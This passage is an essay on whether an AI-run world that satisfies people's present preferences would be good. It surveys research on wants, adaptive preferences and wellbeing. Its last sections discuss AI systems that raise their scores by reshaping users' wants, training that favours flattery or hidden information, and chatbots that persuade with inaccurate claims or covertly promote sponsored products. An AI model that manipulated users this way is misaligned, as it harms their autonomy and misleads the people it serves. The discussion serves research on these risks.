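Economic development did not predict how many people wanted the top prize. This is some evidence against the worry that wants grow with wealth, but the gap between poor and rich countries today is tiny compared with the gap between today and a world of advanced AI. Culture seemed to matter more. Almost 40% of Indonesians chose the top prize, compared with fewer than 20% of people in the UK, and Bain found that more people chose it in countries that accept inequality and emphasise group life. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?*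 notes that China fits this description but had few people with unlimited wants. If culture does shape how much people want, the resources needed to satisfy everyone could change a great deal without anyone getting richer.

### Do wants rise with income?

Economics textbooks usually say that new wants always replace old ones. *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2024) tests this with an American survey from 1975 to 1991, which asked people which of ten goods they had and which they wanted, including a second car, a vacation home and travel. The economist Richard Easterlin had concluded from the same survey that people wanted about two more of these goods than they had, however much they earned. Bain and Bongiorno say he relied on selected parts of the data. Using all 11,865 respondents, they found that about a third had no unmet wants on the list, and that people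 with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants on average.

The list had only ten goods, so someone who owned all ten couldn't report an unmet want, and some of the decline in unmet wants with income was inevitable. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain says that reviewers treated the short list as a fundamental flaw, and he replies that nobody had held it against Easterlin. To get round the problem, Bain also used broader questions from the survey, and found that only about half of people wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average.

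The share of people who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bain suggests this was because people had to rely more on themselves as public services shrank. If so, people should want wealth less in a world where everyone's preferences are satisfied, since nobody there would need savings in case they fell ill. But this explanation is a guess about one trend in one country. The trend does show that the amount people want can shift within a couple of decades. Many of the things people want in a much richer world may also be things nobody has thought of yet, just as no list from 1975 could have included a smartphone.

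New wants don't have to take many resources to satisfy, however. Berggren argues in *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation* that people who pursue higher standards also raise the benchmark they judge results by, so each improvement pleases them only briefly. A musician who keeps hearing new faults in her playing may never be satisfied, but she needs only an instrument and time to practise. Whether wants use up resources depends more on how much each new one requires than on whether they ever end.

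### Ideal lives beyond what money buys now

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked about things that nobody can simply buy today. They surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, then repeated the study with 5,650 people in 27. Participants marked their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem from 0 to 100. They also gave their ideal IQ and said how long they would like to live, first if they aged normally and then if a pill kept them young.

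The average answers on the scales were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of people wanted complete health, but fewer than one in ten wanted happiness without any sadness. Their average ideal IQ was about 123. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, rising to just 120 with the pill, and 29.3% of people wanted to live forever if they could stay young.

Most participants would surely accept perfect health if it were free, so their answers don't show that most people want only about three-quarters of the good things available. Some people may avoid the end of any scale. Hornsey and colleagues argue against this explanation, but mainly to show that the differences they found between cultures are real. People from countries influenced by traditions such as Buddhism and Confucianism gave more moderate answers about themselves, but not about the ideal society. Even if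 that rules out a cultural habit of avoiding extremes, people everywhere could still have avoided the top of the scale.

The happiness scale also measured the balance between happiness and sadness rather than the amount of happiness. Someone who wants to grieve at funerals might still want to be ten times happier the rest of the time. IQ, by contrast, measures rank. The average is set at 100, so if everyone became cleverer by the same amount, testers would reset the scale. Ten billion people can't all have an IQ of 123, although they could all become as clever as someone who scores 123 today.

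The lifespan answers were the least stable. With the pill, the median Peruvian wanted 150 years in the first study and 500 in the second, while the median in China fell from about 200 to 120. People were guessing about a situation nobody has experienced. Someone who says at 40 that 120 years would be enough might well want more at 119 if they were still healthy and had friends and plans.

These surveys are evidence against the idea that everyone wants as much as possible of everything. We can learn much less from them about what people would choose after centuries of abundance, or what the most demanding people would do with a galaxy.

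### Wants that need not run out

The wish to live forever is probably the most common want that has no natural end. Keeping someone comfortable for 1,000 years takes about ten times as many resources as keeping them comfortable for 100. The Sun has roughly five billion years left, so anyone who wanted to live literally forever would eventually need fuel from other stars.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes stranger wants that could also grow in proportion to resources. Someone might want 2,000 identical, blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Someone else might want more and more shrines to their own image, knowing the shrines benefit nobody else. Another person might want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has.

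People with wants like these would soon compete for the same resources. If the 20 billion reachable galaxies were divided equally among ten billion people, each person would get two. If only one person in a thousand collected galaxies and everyone else gave theirs up, each collector would have 2,000 and would still want more. Someone who wants copies of themselves could demand even more, because each identical copy would presumably want more copies too.

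Rivals who care only about their relative share could agree to use fewer resources. Suppose two artists each care only about their share of the galactic art that they make between them. Each has half whether they make one installation each or a billion each, but a billion each takes a billion times as much material. They could therefore agree to make one each and lose nothing. Two collectors who want more galaxies would each lose something they wanted if they agreed to stop at one.

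A want of this kind can have no effect on a person's spending while they are relatively poor. Suppose that spending x on comfort gives someone √x units of satisfaction, and that spending y on a galaxy collection gives 0.001y, with x and y measured in multiples of today's average income. Each extra unit spent on comfort then adds about 1/(2√x) units of satisfaction. When x reaches 250,000, this falls to 0.001, the same as for a unit spent on galaxies, and from then on the person spends all extra money on galaxies.

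| Total wealth | Spent on comfort | Spent on galaxies | Share spent on galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 million | 250,000 | 750,000 | 75% |
| 1 billion | 250,000 | 999,750,000 | 99.975% |

Even with a thousand times today's average income, this person would spend nothing on galaxies, and could honestly say so in a survey. If their desire for galaxies were a thousand times weaker, they would start spending on galaxies only after spending 250 billion times today's average income on comfort.

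People whose ordinary wants level off quickly would start collecting sooner. If comfort followed the formula 1 − 1/x, which has an upper limit, the collector would start buying galaxies at about 32 times today's income rather than 250,000 times. This is awkward for the optimistic argument, which relies in large part on ordinary wants being easy to satisfy. The easier they are to satisfy, the sooner people would spend the rest of their income on any unlimited want they have.

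Diminishing returns alone aren't enough either. If someone could have 10²² times the resources they have in the satisfied world, then under a linear formula they get one part in 10²² of the satisfaction they could have. Under a square-root formula they get one part in 10¹¹, which is still almost nothing. Neither formula fits people who chose $10 million when they could have had $100 billion, because in both, more is always better.

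The satisfied world can therefore leave the rest of the universe unused only if almost nobody has unlimited wants, or if something stops those who do from acting on them. If even one person in a million had unlimited wants, those 10,000 people could each claim two million galaxies. Others might want the surplus for altruistic purposes, but self-interest alone could use it up.

### Waste, reserve or nature preserve

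On a linear view, leaving nearly all the stars unused wastes almost everything humanity could have achieved, but on a bounded view with a low enough limit, it wastes very little. Both judgements assume that nobody will ever use these resources and that they have no value as they are.

People in the satisfied world might instead be keeping the unused galaxies in reserve. They may be content now but want something different after a few thousand years. A civilisation that waited 10,000 years and then used the galaxies well could do nearly as well as one that started at once. Stars would burn fuel in the meantime, and the expansion of the universe would carry distant galaxies out of reach, but over 10,000 years these losses would be a tiny fraction of the total.

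MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about the opposite mistake, in which people quickly use up resources they could have used more efficiently by going slowly. Under one extreme proposal, "aestivation", a civilisation would wait until the universe was much colder, when computing should take less energy. Whether this would work is disputed.

A reserve also needs protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so the first settlers could keep control of them permanently. One determined collector might then end the reserve. Sharing out the galaxies in advance would prevent this, but many would go to people with no use for them, and some to people who would squander them or use them to do harm.

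On certain environmentalist views, untouched space is valuable as it is, so settling other star systems would be a catastrophe however people divided them. The only good outcome might then be to keep most of the reachable universe as a nature preserve forever. Some people whose main concern is preventing suffering could agree, since nobody suffers on a lifeless planet. On views like these, a world that satisfied everyone's present preferences could be close to the best possible future because it would leave so much of space alone. Others think a planet full of flourishing lives is better than a barren rock, and they would see the preserve as a huge loss.

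Some of this conflict could be resolved by setting aside a small share of resources. A person who wants to protect the most beautiful parts of space might be happy with 1% of the reachable galaxies, or 200 million, while other people use the rest. Someone who objects to any space settlement can't accept that compromise. Leaving the galaxies unused but available wouldn't satisfy that person either, because people could decide to use them later. Even people who wanted nothing more for themselves would have to decide whether to keep that option open.

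## Check whether people benefit from getting what they want

Surveys suggest that most people want fairly modest amounts for themselves, so satisfying them seems to take few resources. But this is good news only if people benefit from getting what they want, and if they ask for little because a little is enough. Some people may have stopped wanting things they could never have. Others want something because they have the facts wrong. Even people who make no mistake sometimes get what they want and are no better off. Abundance alone would solve only some of these problems.

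### Wants that form because options are limited

In *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, the social theorist Jon Elster (2016) starts from the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference, because the fox has fitted his wants to what he can get. If all that matters is satisfying preferences, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't harm him, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he expected never to have them, so his indifference is a poor reason to give them to someone else.

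The preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes*, the book that contains the chapter, considers the extreme case of people who could adapt to anything. They would feel satisfied whatever anyone did, as much in a well-run prison as in a utopia, so the advice to satisfy their preferences would give no guidance.

The human cases are more troubling. The economist Amartya Sen warned against judging how well people live by how contented they feel, because people who have been poor or oppressed all their lives may learn to be cheerful about very little. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes people who adapt this way as rating their own wellbeing higher than their circumstances warrant.

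The philosopher Martha Nussbaum met women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum also describes Jayamma, who hauled bricks at a kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't complain, because she was sure nothing would change.

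Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks Nussbaum misreads these women. Baber takes a preference to be a disposition to choose, which a person can have without craving or frustration. On this view, the fox preferred grapes all along, since he would have jumped for them as soon as they came within reach. Jayamma would likewise have taken a better job if anyone had offered her one. Since no such offer was likely, she could keep her bad job and fume about it or keep it and stay calm, and she sensibly stayed calm. Baber says she no longer craves cheese after years of dieting, but would be better off if she could eat it without gaining weight.

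This seems a fairer picture of Jayamma than the claim that hardship has damaged her wants. But it helps the optimist less than it might appear to, because Baber counts what people would choose if they had the relevant information. On that view, someone who has never heard of Sanskrit might still prefer studying it to studying Spanish. Satisfying only present preferences, which people have before they get that information, could leave many of the preferences Baber counts unmet.

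According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Serene Khader, Khader also sees poor women as making reasonable choices from bad options. But she considers preferences themselves faulty when they fail to lead to a flourishing life. The two accounts differ on a woman who has plenty of food and full information but eats so little, out of deference to her husband, that she is malnourished. Her preference is faulty by Khader's standard, while on Baber's account she is simply getting what she prefers.

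People can reasonably adapt their wants to their circumstances. A runner who loses a leg may take up swimming and come to love it. She can understand how her wants changed and still approve, whereas the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour would have to notice that he was fooling himself. Some philosophers therefore hold that whether a want is worth acting on depends on whether the person endorses it on reflection. Without such a test, nearly every want would be suspect, because people learn to love the food, music and work available in their own time and place.

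### Contentment that other people distrust

Calling someone's preferences adaptive can also be a way of dismissing what they say about their own life. Disabled people often say that their lives go well, but others often assume that they have merely adapted to a bad situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*, the assumption that disability makes people badly off has contributed to denying disabled infants life-saving treatment and to valuing disabled lives less when setting healthcare priorities.

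Writing in *Featured Philosop-her* about her book in defence of the disability rights movement, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2015) claims that disability is a valuable part of human diversity and that many of its worst harms are social. She objects that people who dismiss disabled people's contentment as adaptive have usually assumed that disability is bad for a person, which is the point in dispute. The same reasoning would let someone dismiss a gay man's contentment with being gay, on the grounds that he had no choice and had got used to it.

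Kazez (2016) replies that Barnes doesn't take the testimony at face value either. Many of the people Barnes cites celebrate their disabilities, which would make disability a good thing, but Barnes concludes only that it is neutral. Kazez is right that somebody has to interpret what people say. How far to trust them also depends on what they are claiming. A blind woman is very well placed to say whether she values her life as a blind person, but she has no special knowledge of how her life would have gone with sight. Sighted people know no more about that than she does.

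Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither of the two usual accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on wellbeing, justifies a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives. Likewise, if the inhabitants of the satisfied world say they have enough, critics need to show what these people are missing, and can't infer from their contentment that they have adapted.

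### Wants that rest on mistakes

A thirsty man wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Drinking will make him ill, and many philosophers take cases like this to show that wellbeing can't consist in satisfying people's actual desires. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) defends the view that it does. In his simple theory, each satisfied desire adds to a person's wellbeing in proportion to its strength, and each frustrated desire subtracts in the same way. Only desires for things for their own sake count. Drinking satisfies one desire, but the illness frustrates a great many, so the theory already implies that the man is worse off for drinking.

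Heathwood adds that satisfying a desire benefits people only if they still have it when they get what they wanted. He imagines a sleepless viewer who sees a late-night advertisement for a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair and longs to own one. If the viewer no longer wants it when it arrives, he gains nothing from it. If he is delighted with it, he is better off, and Heathwood sees no reason to discount his pleasure because a salesman created the desire. It is harder to say whether the same holds when an AI service creates a desire in order to satisfy it.

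The same arithmetic applies to the fox. If his desire for grapes has a strength of 5, longing for them in vain is worth −5 to him, losing the desire brings him back to 0, and eating them with relish is worth 5. The fox doesn't want grapes now, but eating them would still benefit him because he would want them while eating them. Heathwood similarly argues in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* that someone who has no wish to try a new cuisine, but who would devour it with gusto, would be better off trying it.

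A serious difficulty for the claim that satisfying present preferences is nearly enough is that people might be much better off with different preferences. Suppose a woman has ten desires of strength 5, all satisfied, which gives her a total wellbeing of 50. If she had developed other tastes, she would have had twenty desires of strength 8, also all satisfied, for a total of 160. She has everything she wants, but less than a third of the wellbeing she could have had. The numbers are invented, but Heathwood notes that some tastes serve people better than others because they are more intense or take longer to grow stale. So a theory that accepts people's desires as they are doesn't imply that people whose desires are all satisfied have nearly the best lives available to them.

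People also can't tell whether they benefited by asking themselves whether they regret anything. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines staying at home with *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. He might equally never have regretted going to the party. If a lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would have been better than the other. Parfit suggests comparing how strongly he would have preferred each choice after making it, which requires knowing what he would have preferred after the evening that didn't happen.

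Heathwood imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want all of them and stop missing your old life. You would end up with far more satisfied desires than you have now. Heathwood concludes that the new life would be better for you, though he would refuse it himself and doesn't think refusing is irrational. Almost everyone would refuse, given their present preferences. If Heathwood is right, respecting those preferences leaves people with less wellbeing than they could have had.

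### Wants that do nothing for the person who has them

In Parfit's best-known case on this subject, which involves no false belief, he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and the desire will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and neither the desire nor the injection will be pleasant or painful in itself. Otherwise your life will go on as before.

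Most people would refuse the drug, and would regret the addiction if Parfit injected them anyway. But suppose their desire for the drug has a strength of 10 each morning and their regret a strength of 2 each day. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires minus frustrated ones, the addiction adds 8 a day to their wellbeing, or 116,800 over forty years. Parfit finds it absurd to call this a benefit.

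Parfit shows that we can't fix this by ignoring every desire a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony would prefer not to have their desire for the agony to stop, so ignoring that desire would imply that great pain isn't bad for them. He suggests counting only global preferences, meaning preferences about one's whole life or about some part of it taken as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, so on this view becoming an addict makes your life worse.

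Heathwood doubts both the repair and the example. Someone can consider this morning's injection "as a whole" too, so it is unclear why the desire for it isn't global. It is also hard to imagine wanting something intensely, knowing that you are getting it, still wanting it as it happens, and feeling no pleasure. If the addict does feel pleasure, and has no side effects or trouble getting the drug, the addiction seems much like a fondness for morning coffee.

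Heathwood offers a different solution in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019). A person can want something merely in the sense of being disposed to get it, or can find it genuinely attractive. Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every radio he sees without caring whether any of them plays. Heathwood says that only genuine attraction matters to wellbeing, so the man gains nothing from turning on the radios, and an addict who takes a drug in the same way gains nothing from it. On this view, an addict who finds the drug genuinely attractive does benefit.

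Most of us have a few habits like checking our phones without looking forward to what is on them. An AI that inferred people's wants from their behaviour would satisfy these habits too, and it would overestimate how much good it was doing.

Some sincere desires are too remote to benefit the person who has them. Parfit imagines that he meets a stranger who seems to be dying, and he strongly hopes the stranger will be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit learning of it. The stranger is better off, but it seems odd to say that Parfit is too. Parfit would count only desires about one's own life. Heathwood thinks that rule excludes too much, because a devoted fan surely gains something when their team wins. But he admits that cases like the stranger make the simple theory he defended probably false.

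Another problem is that people may want trivial things. John Rawls imagined a man whose chief desire is to count the blades of grass on various lawns. Heathwood accepts that such a man can have a high level of wellbeing, and attributes our dismay to his life's lack of excellence. He also points out that a theory of wellbeing doesn't settle whether a world full of contented people is a good one, so someone who thinks people benefit from satisfying their actual desires can still reject the last step of the optimist's argument. Parfit tentatively suggests a mixed view, on which people benefit from knowledge, love, rational activity and beauty only while strongly wanting them. On this view, neither the grass-counter nor a scholar who is sick of scholarship would gain much.

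### Satisfying what people would want if they knew more

Instead of satisfying present preferences, society could try to satisfy idealised ones. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what they would want if they foresaw and fully imagined the results of every course open to them. Parfit notes that Sidgwick later rejected the idea. Richard Brandt gave special weight to desires that survive repeated, vivid attention to the relevant facts. Peter Railton suggested asking what a fully informed version of you would want your actual self to want.

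Railton's extra step matters because what your idealised self wants for itself may not suit you. A fully informed version of you knows how every detective novel ends and has no wish to read one, but you might still enjoy it. Similarly, a better-educated version of you might long for five hours of difficult opera that would bore you as you are now. An AI that gave people whatever their idealised selves wanted for themselves could bore them with opera and leave out novels they would enjoy. If it asked instead what those selves would recommend for the actual person, it could suggest the novel, or a shorter opera to begin with.

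Heathwood thinks idealised theories are untenable even so, and refers readers to objections by David Sobel, Connie Rosati and David Enoch. Sobel doubts that anyone could be informed in the way these theories require, because comparing different lives requires knowing what each is like from the inside. Part of the experience of living in a sheltered religious community is not knowing much about the alternatives, so someone who has tried them all can no longer have that experience. Rosati argues that taking in so much information would change a person's character, which makes it unclear why the changed person should have authority over what is good for the original one.

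Enoch asks why anyone who thinks a person's desires determine what is good for them should want to improve those desires first. We trust a working clock over a broken one because there is a correct time for it to show. If what is good for people depends only on what they want, there is nothing for better-informed desires to be more accurate about.

These objections are strongest against extreme idealisation. Telling the thirsty man about the river doesn't make him a different person, and he will be grateful. A sensible version of the satisfied world would surely give such warnings and let people sample things before choosing them. But the more information and experience it offers, the less it depends on present preferences and the stronger the objections become. Whether different people's idealised preferences would agree is a separate question.

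### How reports change when circumstances do

Psychologists have observed people changing their attitudes to suit events. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes three field studies by Kristin Laurin, the first on a San Francisco ban on the sale of plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents just before the ban took effect and 50 the following week, and the second group viewed the ban more favourably.

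In Ontario, Laurin asked smokers how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law would soon forbid it, such as parks and restaurant patios. She asked 127 of them again two days before the law took effect, and another 121 two days after. Only the second group lowered their estimates, as if to persuade themselves that the law hardly affected them. Finally, she surveyed 621 Americans twice before Donald Trump's first inauguration and once in the three days after it. Respondents were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about him as to become more negative. The shift appeared even among people who disliked his performance at the inauguration and people who said they had learned nothing new about him.

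The San Francisco study is tiny, and residents may have found the ban less of a nuisance than they had feared. That explanation works less well for the inauguration, where people's opinions changed within days although they reported learning nothing new. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, argue that the process can begin earlier, with events seeming more desirable as they seem more likely. The strength of the process varies. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

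This evidence is about approval of policies and politicians rather than people's satisfaction with their own lives. Panel studies measure life satisfaction more directly, and they follow the same people for years. Following the same people matters because unhappy people are more likely to lose their jobs, for example, so comparing the unemployed with everyone else would exaggerate the harm of unemployment.

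The psychologist Richard Lucas studied how people adapt to life events, using two large national panels, one German and one British. The Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* reports that most people returned to their earlier level of satisfaction within a couple of years of marrying. People who became disabled recovered much less. Lucas tracked 679 of them in the German panel for about seven years before and after the disability began, and 272 in the British panel for about three and a half years before and five years after. Their happiness dropped by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and then recovered little. Someone who started in the middle of the population would fall to roughly the 34th percentile with the smaller drop and the 10th with the larger one.

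Other researchers analysed one of the same data sets with a different statistical model and found considerable adaptation, so the amount of recovery is uncertain. The initial fall is better established. Poole (2022), a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, used nine rounds of a British survey from 2009 to 2018 and found that severe but short-term disabilities lowered life satisfaction by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the year they began.

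These results don't refute Barnes. They come from people who became disabled as adults, many of whom presumably also lost work, income or company, and the averages don't separate how much of the fall came from the impairment and how much from those other losses. They also provide little evidence about people disabled since birth, who have no earlier level to return to.

Even a full recovery in ratings would be open to interpretation. Suppose someone rates her life at 5 out of 7 before an illness, 3 just after it and 5 again some years later. She may feel as good as she used to, she may have come to care about different things, or she may be using the scale differently, so that a 5 now means "good, considering my illness". Health economists who study quality of life try to separate these possibilities, because using the scale differently doesn't make anyone's life better.

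The panel studies rule out the extreme possibility that people adapt to everything and their answers mean nothing, because people go on reporting real losses for years. But these studies detect change by comparing each person with their own past. If people have never had something, and nobody they know has it either, their answers may not reflect its absence.

### Which wants would change in a world of plenty

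Some adaptive preferences would disappear almost at once in a world that satisfied everyone's present preferences. Anyone who gave something up because it was too hard to get would take it up again. The fox would jump for the grapes, and Jayamma would leave the kiln. Baber's account fits these cases best, because these people were always ready to choose differently.

Wants that depend on information would change more slowly. Much depends on how AI finds out what people want. If it waits for requests, villagers who have never thought of asking for a health visitor may not get one. If it shows people what is available and lets them try things, it can bring out wants of this kind, but it then goes beyond present preferences.

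A third group of wants would persist because nothing seems to be missing. Someone who decided at ten that she was hopeless at music may have no interest in it at fifty, even if she is offered a free and endlessly patient teacher. If she would have loved playing the cello, she is missing out, but we couldn't tell that from her present preferences. Other lasting wants may involve no loss. Some deaf people would presumably turn down a free cure because they value their language and community, and Barnes is right that nobody should treat this as a symptom.

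The most important example may be the wish to live only a little longer than people do now, which was the typical answer in the surveys of ideal lives even when a pill would keep people young. Nobody has ever been able to live past 200 in good health, so everyone has had reason to accept that they won't. Still, it would be circular to call the wish adaptive merely because one thinks longer lives are better.

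A fairer test would be to offer people the pill and let them decide again each year. Surveys could show whether those who kept accepting another healthy year were glad they had, but not whether those who stopped had done so too soon, because they would no longer be alive to answer.

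## Check whether the wants were shaped by the systems that satisfy them

In the satisfied world, AI systems find out what people want, supply it, and probably talk with them every day. These systems can raise the share of wants they meet either by giving people what they want or by changing their wants into ones that are easier to meet. A preference shift happens when the system serving someone changes what that person wants. Unlike adaptive preferences, which come from having too few options, a preference shift can happen to someone who has every option.

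A system can shape its users' wants without anyone planning it. If developers reward a system for satisfying its users, and nudging them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy raises its score, training will tend to produce a system that does so.

### A want that gets cheaper

Suppose an AI service arranges one evening a week for Maya, who loves playing music with other people. Such evenings stay expensive even in a rich world because they take up other people's time. She also mildly enjoys the videos the service can generate for her at almost no cost. An evening of music is worth 20 to her and costs 10 to provide, while an evening of videos is worth 6 and costs 1. But one evening of well-chosen videos would permanently change her tastes, making videos worth 18 to her and music only 5.

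The service aims for the highest total of satisfaction minus cost over two weeks. Its best plan is either music in both weeks or videos in both weeks, depending on which of Maya's preferences count:

| Preferences that count | Music both weeks | Videos both weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial (before the first evening) | 20 | 10 |
| Current (at the time of each evening) | 20 | 22 |
| Final (after the second evening) | 20 | 34 |

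By her initial preferences, each video evening scores 6 − 1 = 5. By her current preferences, the first scores 5 and the second scores 18 − 1 = 17. By her final preferences, which include the new taste, both evenings score 17, even though she didn't much enjoy the first one at the time.

But if music cost nothing to provide, it would score 40 and beat the videos on every row. Changing Maya's tastes raises the score only if an evening of music costs more than 9, judged by her current preferences, or more than 3, judged by her final ones. So where nearly everything is cheap, a system will often do best by giving people what they already want, which counts in the optimist's favour.

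However, it covers only the wants that become cheap to satisfy, and wants for other people's time or for collections of galaxies don't. Conflicting wants are the hardest to meet. The satisfied world leaves them out, but a system that counted them as failures could improve its record by talking one side out of what it wants. Cheap goods also don't remove the incentive if the new taste is stronger than the old one. If videos came to be worth 25 to Maya, they would overtake even free music in the fifth week.

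### Whose preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. Standard models score everything an AI agent does with one fixed reward function. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences, and the AI's actions can change that state. Someone then has to decide which state of mind to use when scoring the AI's actions. That decision doesn't matter if one course of action scores best under every state the person could reach, but otherwise it is an ethical choice.

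In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. He rates this content at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. If each item counts according to how Bob feels at the time, the total is positive by the third item. If only his final view counts, it is positive after one. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity between this second way of counting and the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. Because the rating comes last, training can favour flattery or hiding information.

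Going by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if the AI learned them before he was converted. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the rule implies that the AI should keep him one, and bring him back if he stops believing. The rule can even lead an AI to change people for the worse. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, although the life wouldn't make him happy. An AI that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

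Initial preferences also give no credit for welcome changes, such as coming to love the cello after years of indifference to music.

Another option is to ask what the person would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. This lets people change their minds, but it gives no credit to an AI that helps them develop better tastes than they would have alone. And if everyone had grown up with AI, we could only guess at what they would have wanted without it.

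Limiting how far ahead a system plans would only partly avoid the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove a result that supports such a limit. Suppose an AI can permanently move a person from one set of preferences to another. If the best long-run average satisfaction is higher after the move, then over a long enough period, any policy that maximises satisfaction by the preferences the person has at each moment will make the move. A system that plans only a little way ahead has less reason to. But some harmful influence brings immediate rewards. Clickbait gets clicks today and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead would avoid it.

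Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight rules they compare either permits unwanted influence or is so cautious that the AI can do very little. They add that we can't identify bad influence from the scores alone. If the AI coaxed Bob into daily exercise, which he hated at first and then loved, the scores could be identical, yet most people would approve.

### What AI does to opinions

Simulations show that recommender systems can have an incentive to change their users' tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes changed as they chose from what a recommender showed them. Training the recommender to maximise long-term engagement pushed users' tastes towards a single point, and training it to consider only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. When the recommendations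 were random, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. Penalising the shift reduced it, and users still engaged with the recommendations. The researchers noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

Experiments with real people have tested whether AI writing assistants change opinions. In the 2023 paper *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 1,506 participants replied to a social media post, some with a writing assistant that argued for one side. Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his team later ran two experiments in which over 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who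 didn't. This included people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Chatbots can have a larger effect when developers instruct them to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted with an AI or a human. The AI changed people's views on British policy more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against it. Its advantage seemed to come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

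Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36–42% of the effect remained after one month.

One conversation therefore has a small lasting effect, but people in the satisfied world would talk to AI constantly. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each conversation moves them 10 points, and 40% of any shift remains a month later. Their total shift would settle at about 17 points just after each conversation and about 7 just before the next. This assumes that the effects of repeated conversations add up, which these experiments didn't test.

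The evidence of lasting change in moral judgments is thinner. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, then to discuss some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. Lenient ratings rose from about 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, strict ones fell from about 7.5 to 7.1, and both changes were still there two weeks later. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed the same. But the persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out this drift as the explanation, but only 26 people gave lenient ratings to begin with.

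### From opinions to wants

Values affect what people choose in many situations, so they are closer to wants than an opinion about the death penalty, which can change without affecting what someone wants for their own life. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything. The others read a fixed AI-written text. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal interests and away from their relations with others by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

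Even a shift this short could matter if it happened in most conversations, because people who consulted AI all day would then spend much of their time in a more self-interested frame of mind. The claim that most wants are personal would become more accurate for them, partly because of the AI.

AI can also change what people choose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, secretly marked a fifth of the titles in a real e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 keen readers pick one book. Of those who used a search page that put sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those whose chatbot had instructions to promote them. Many readers have no strong preference between two novels, though, so the chatbot may have changed their choice without changing their taste.

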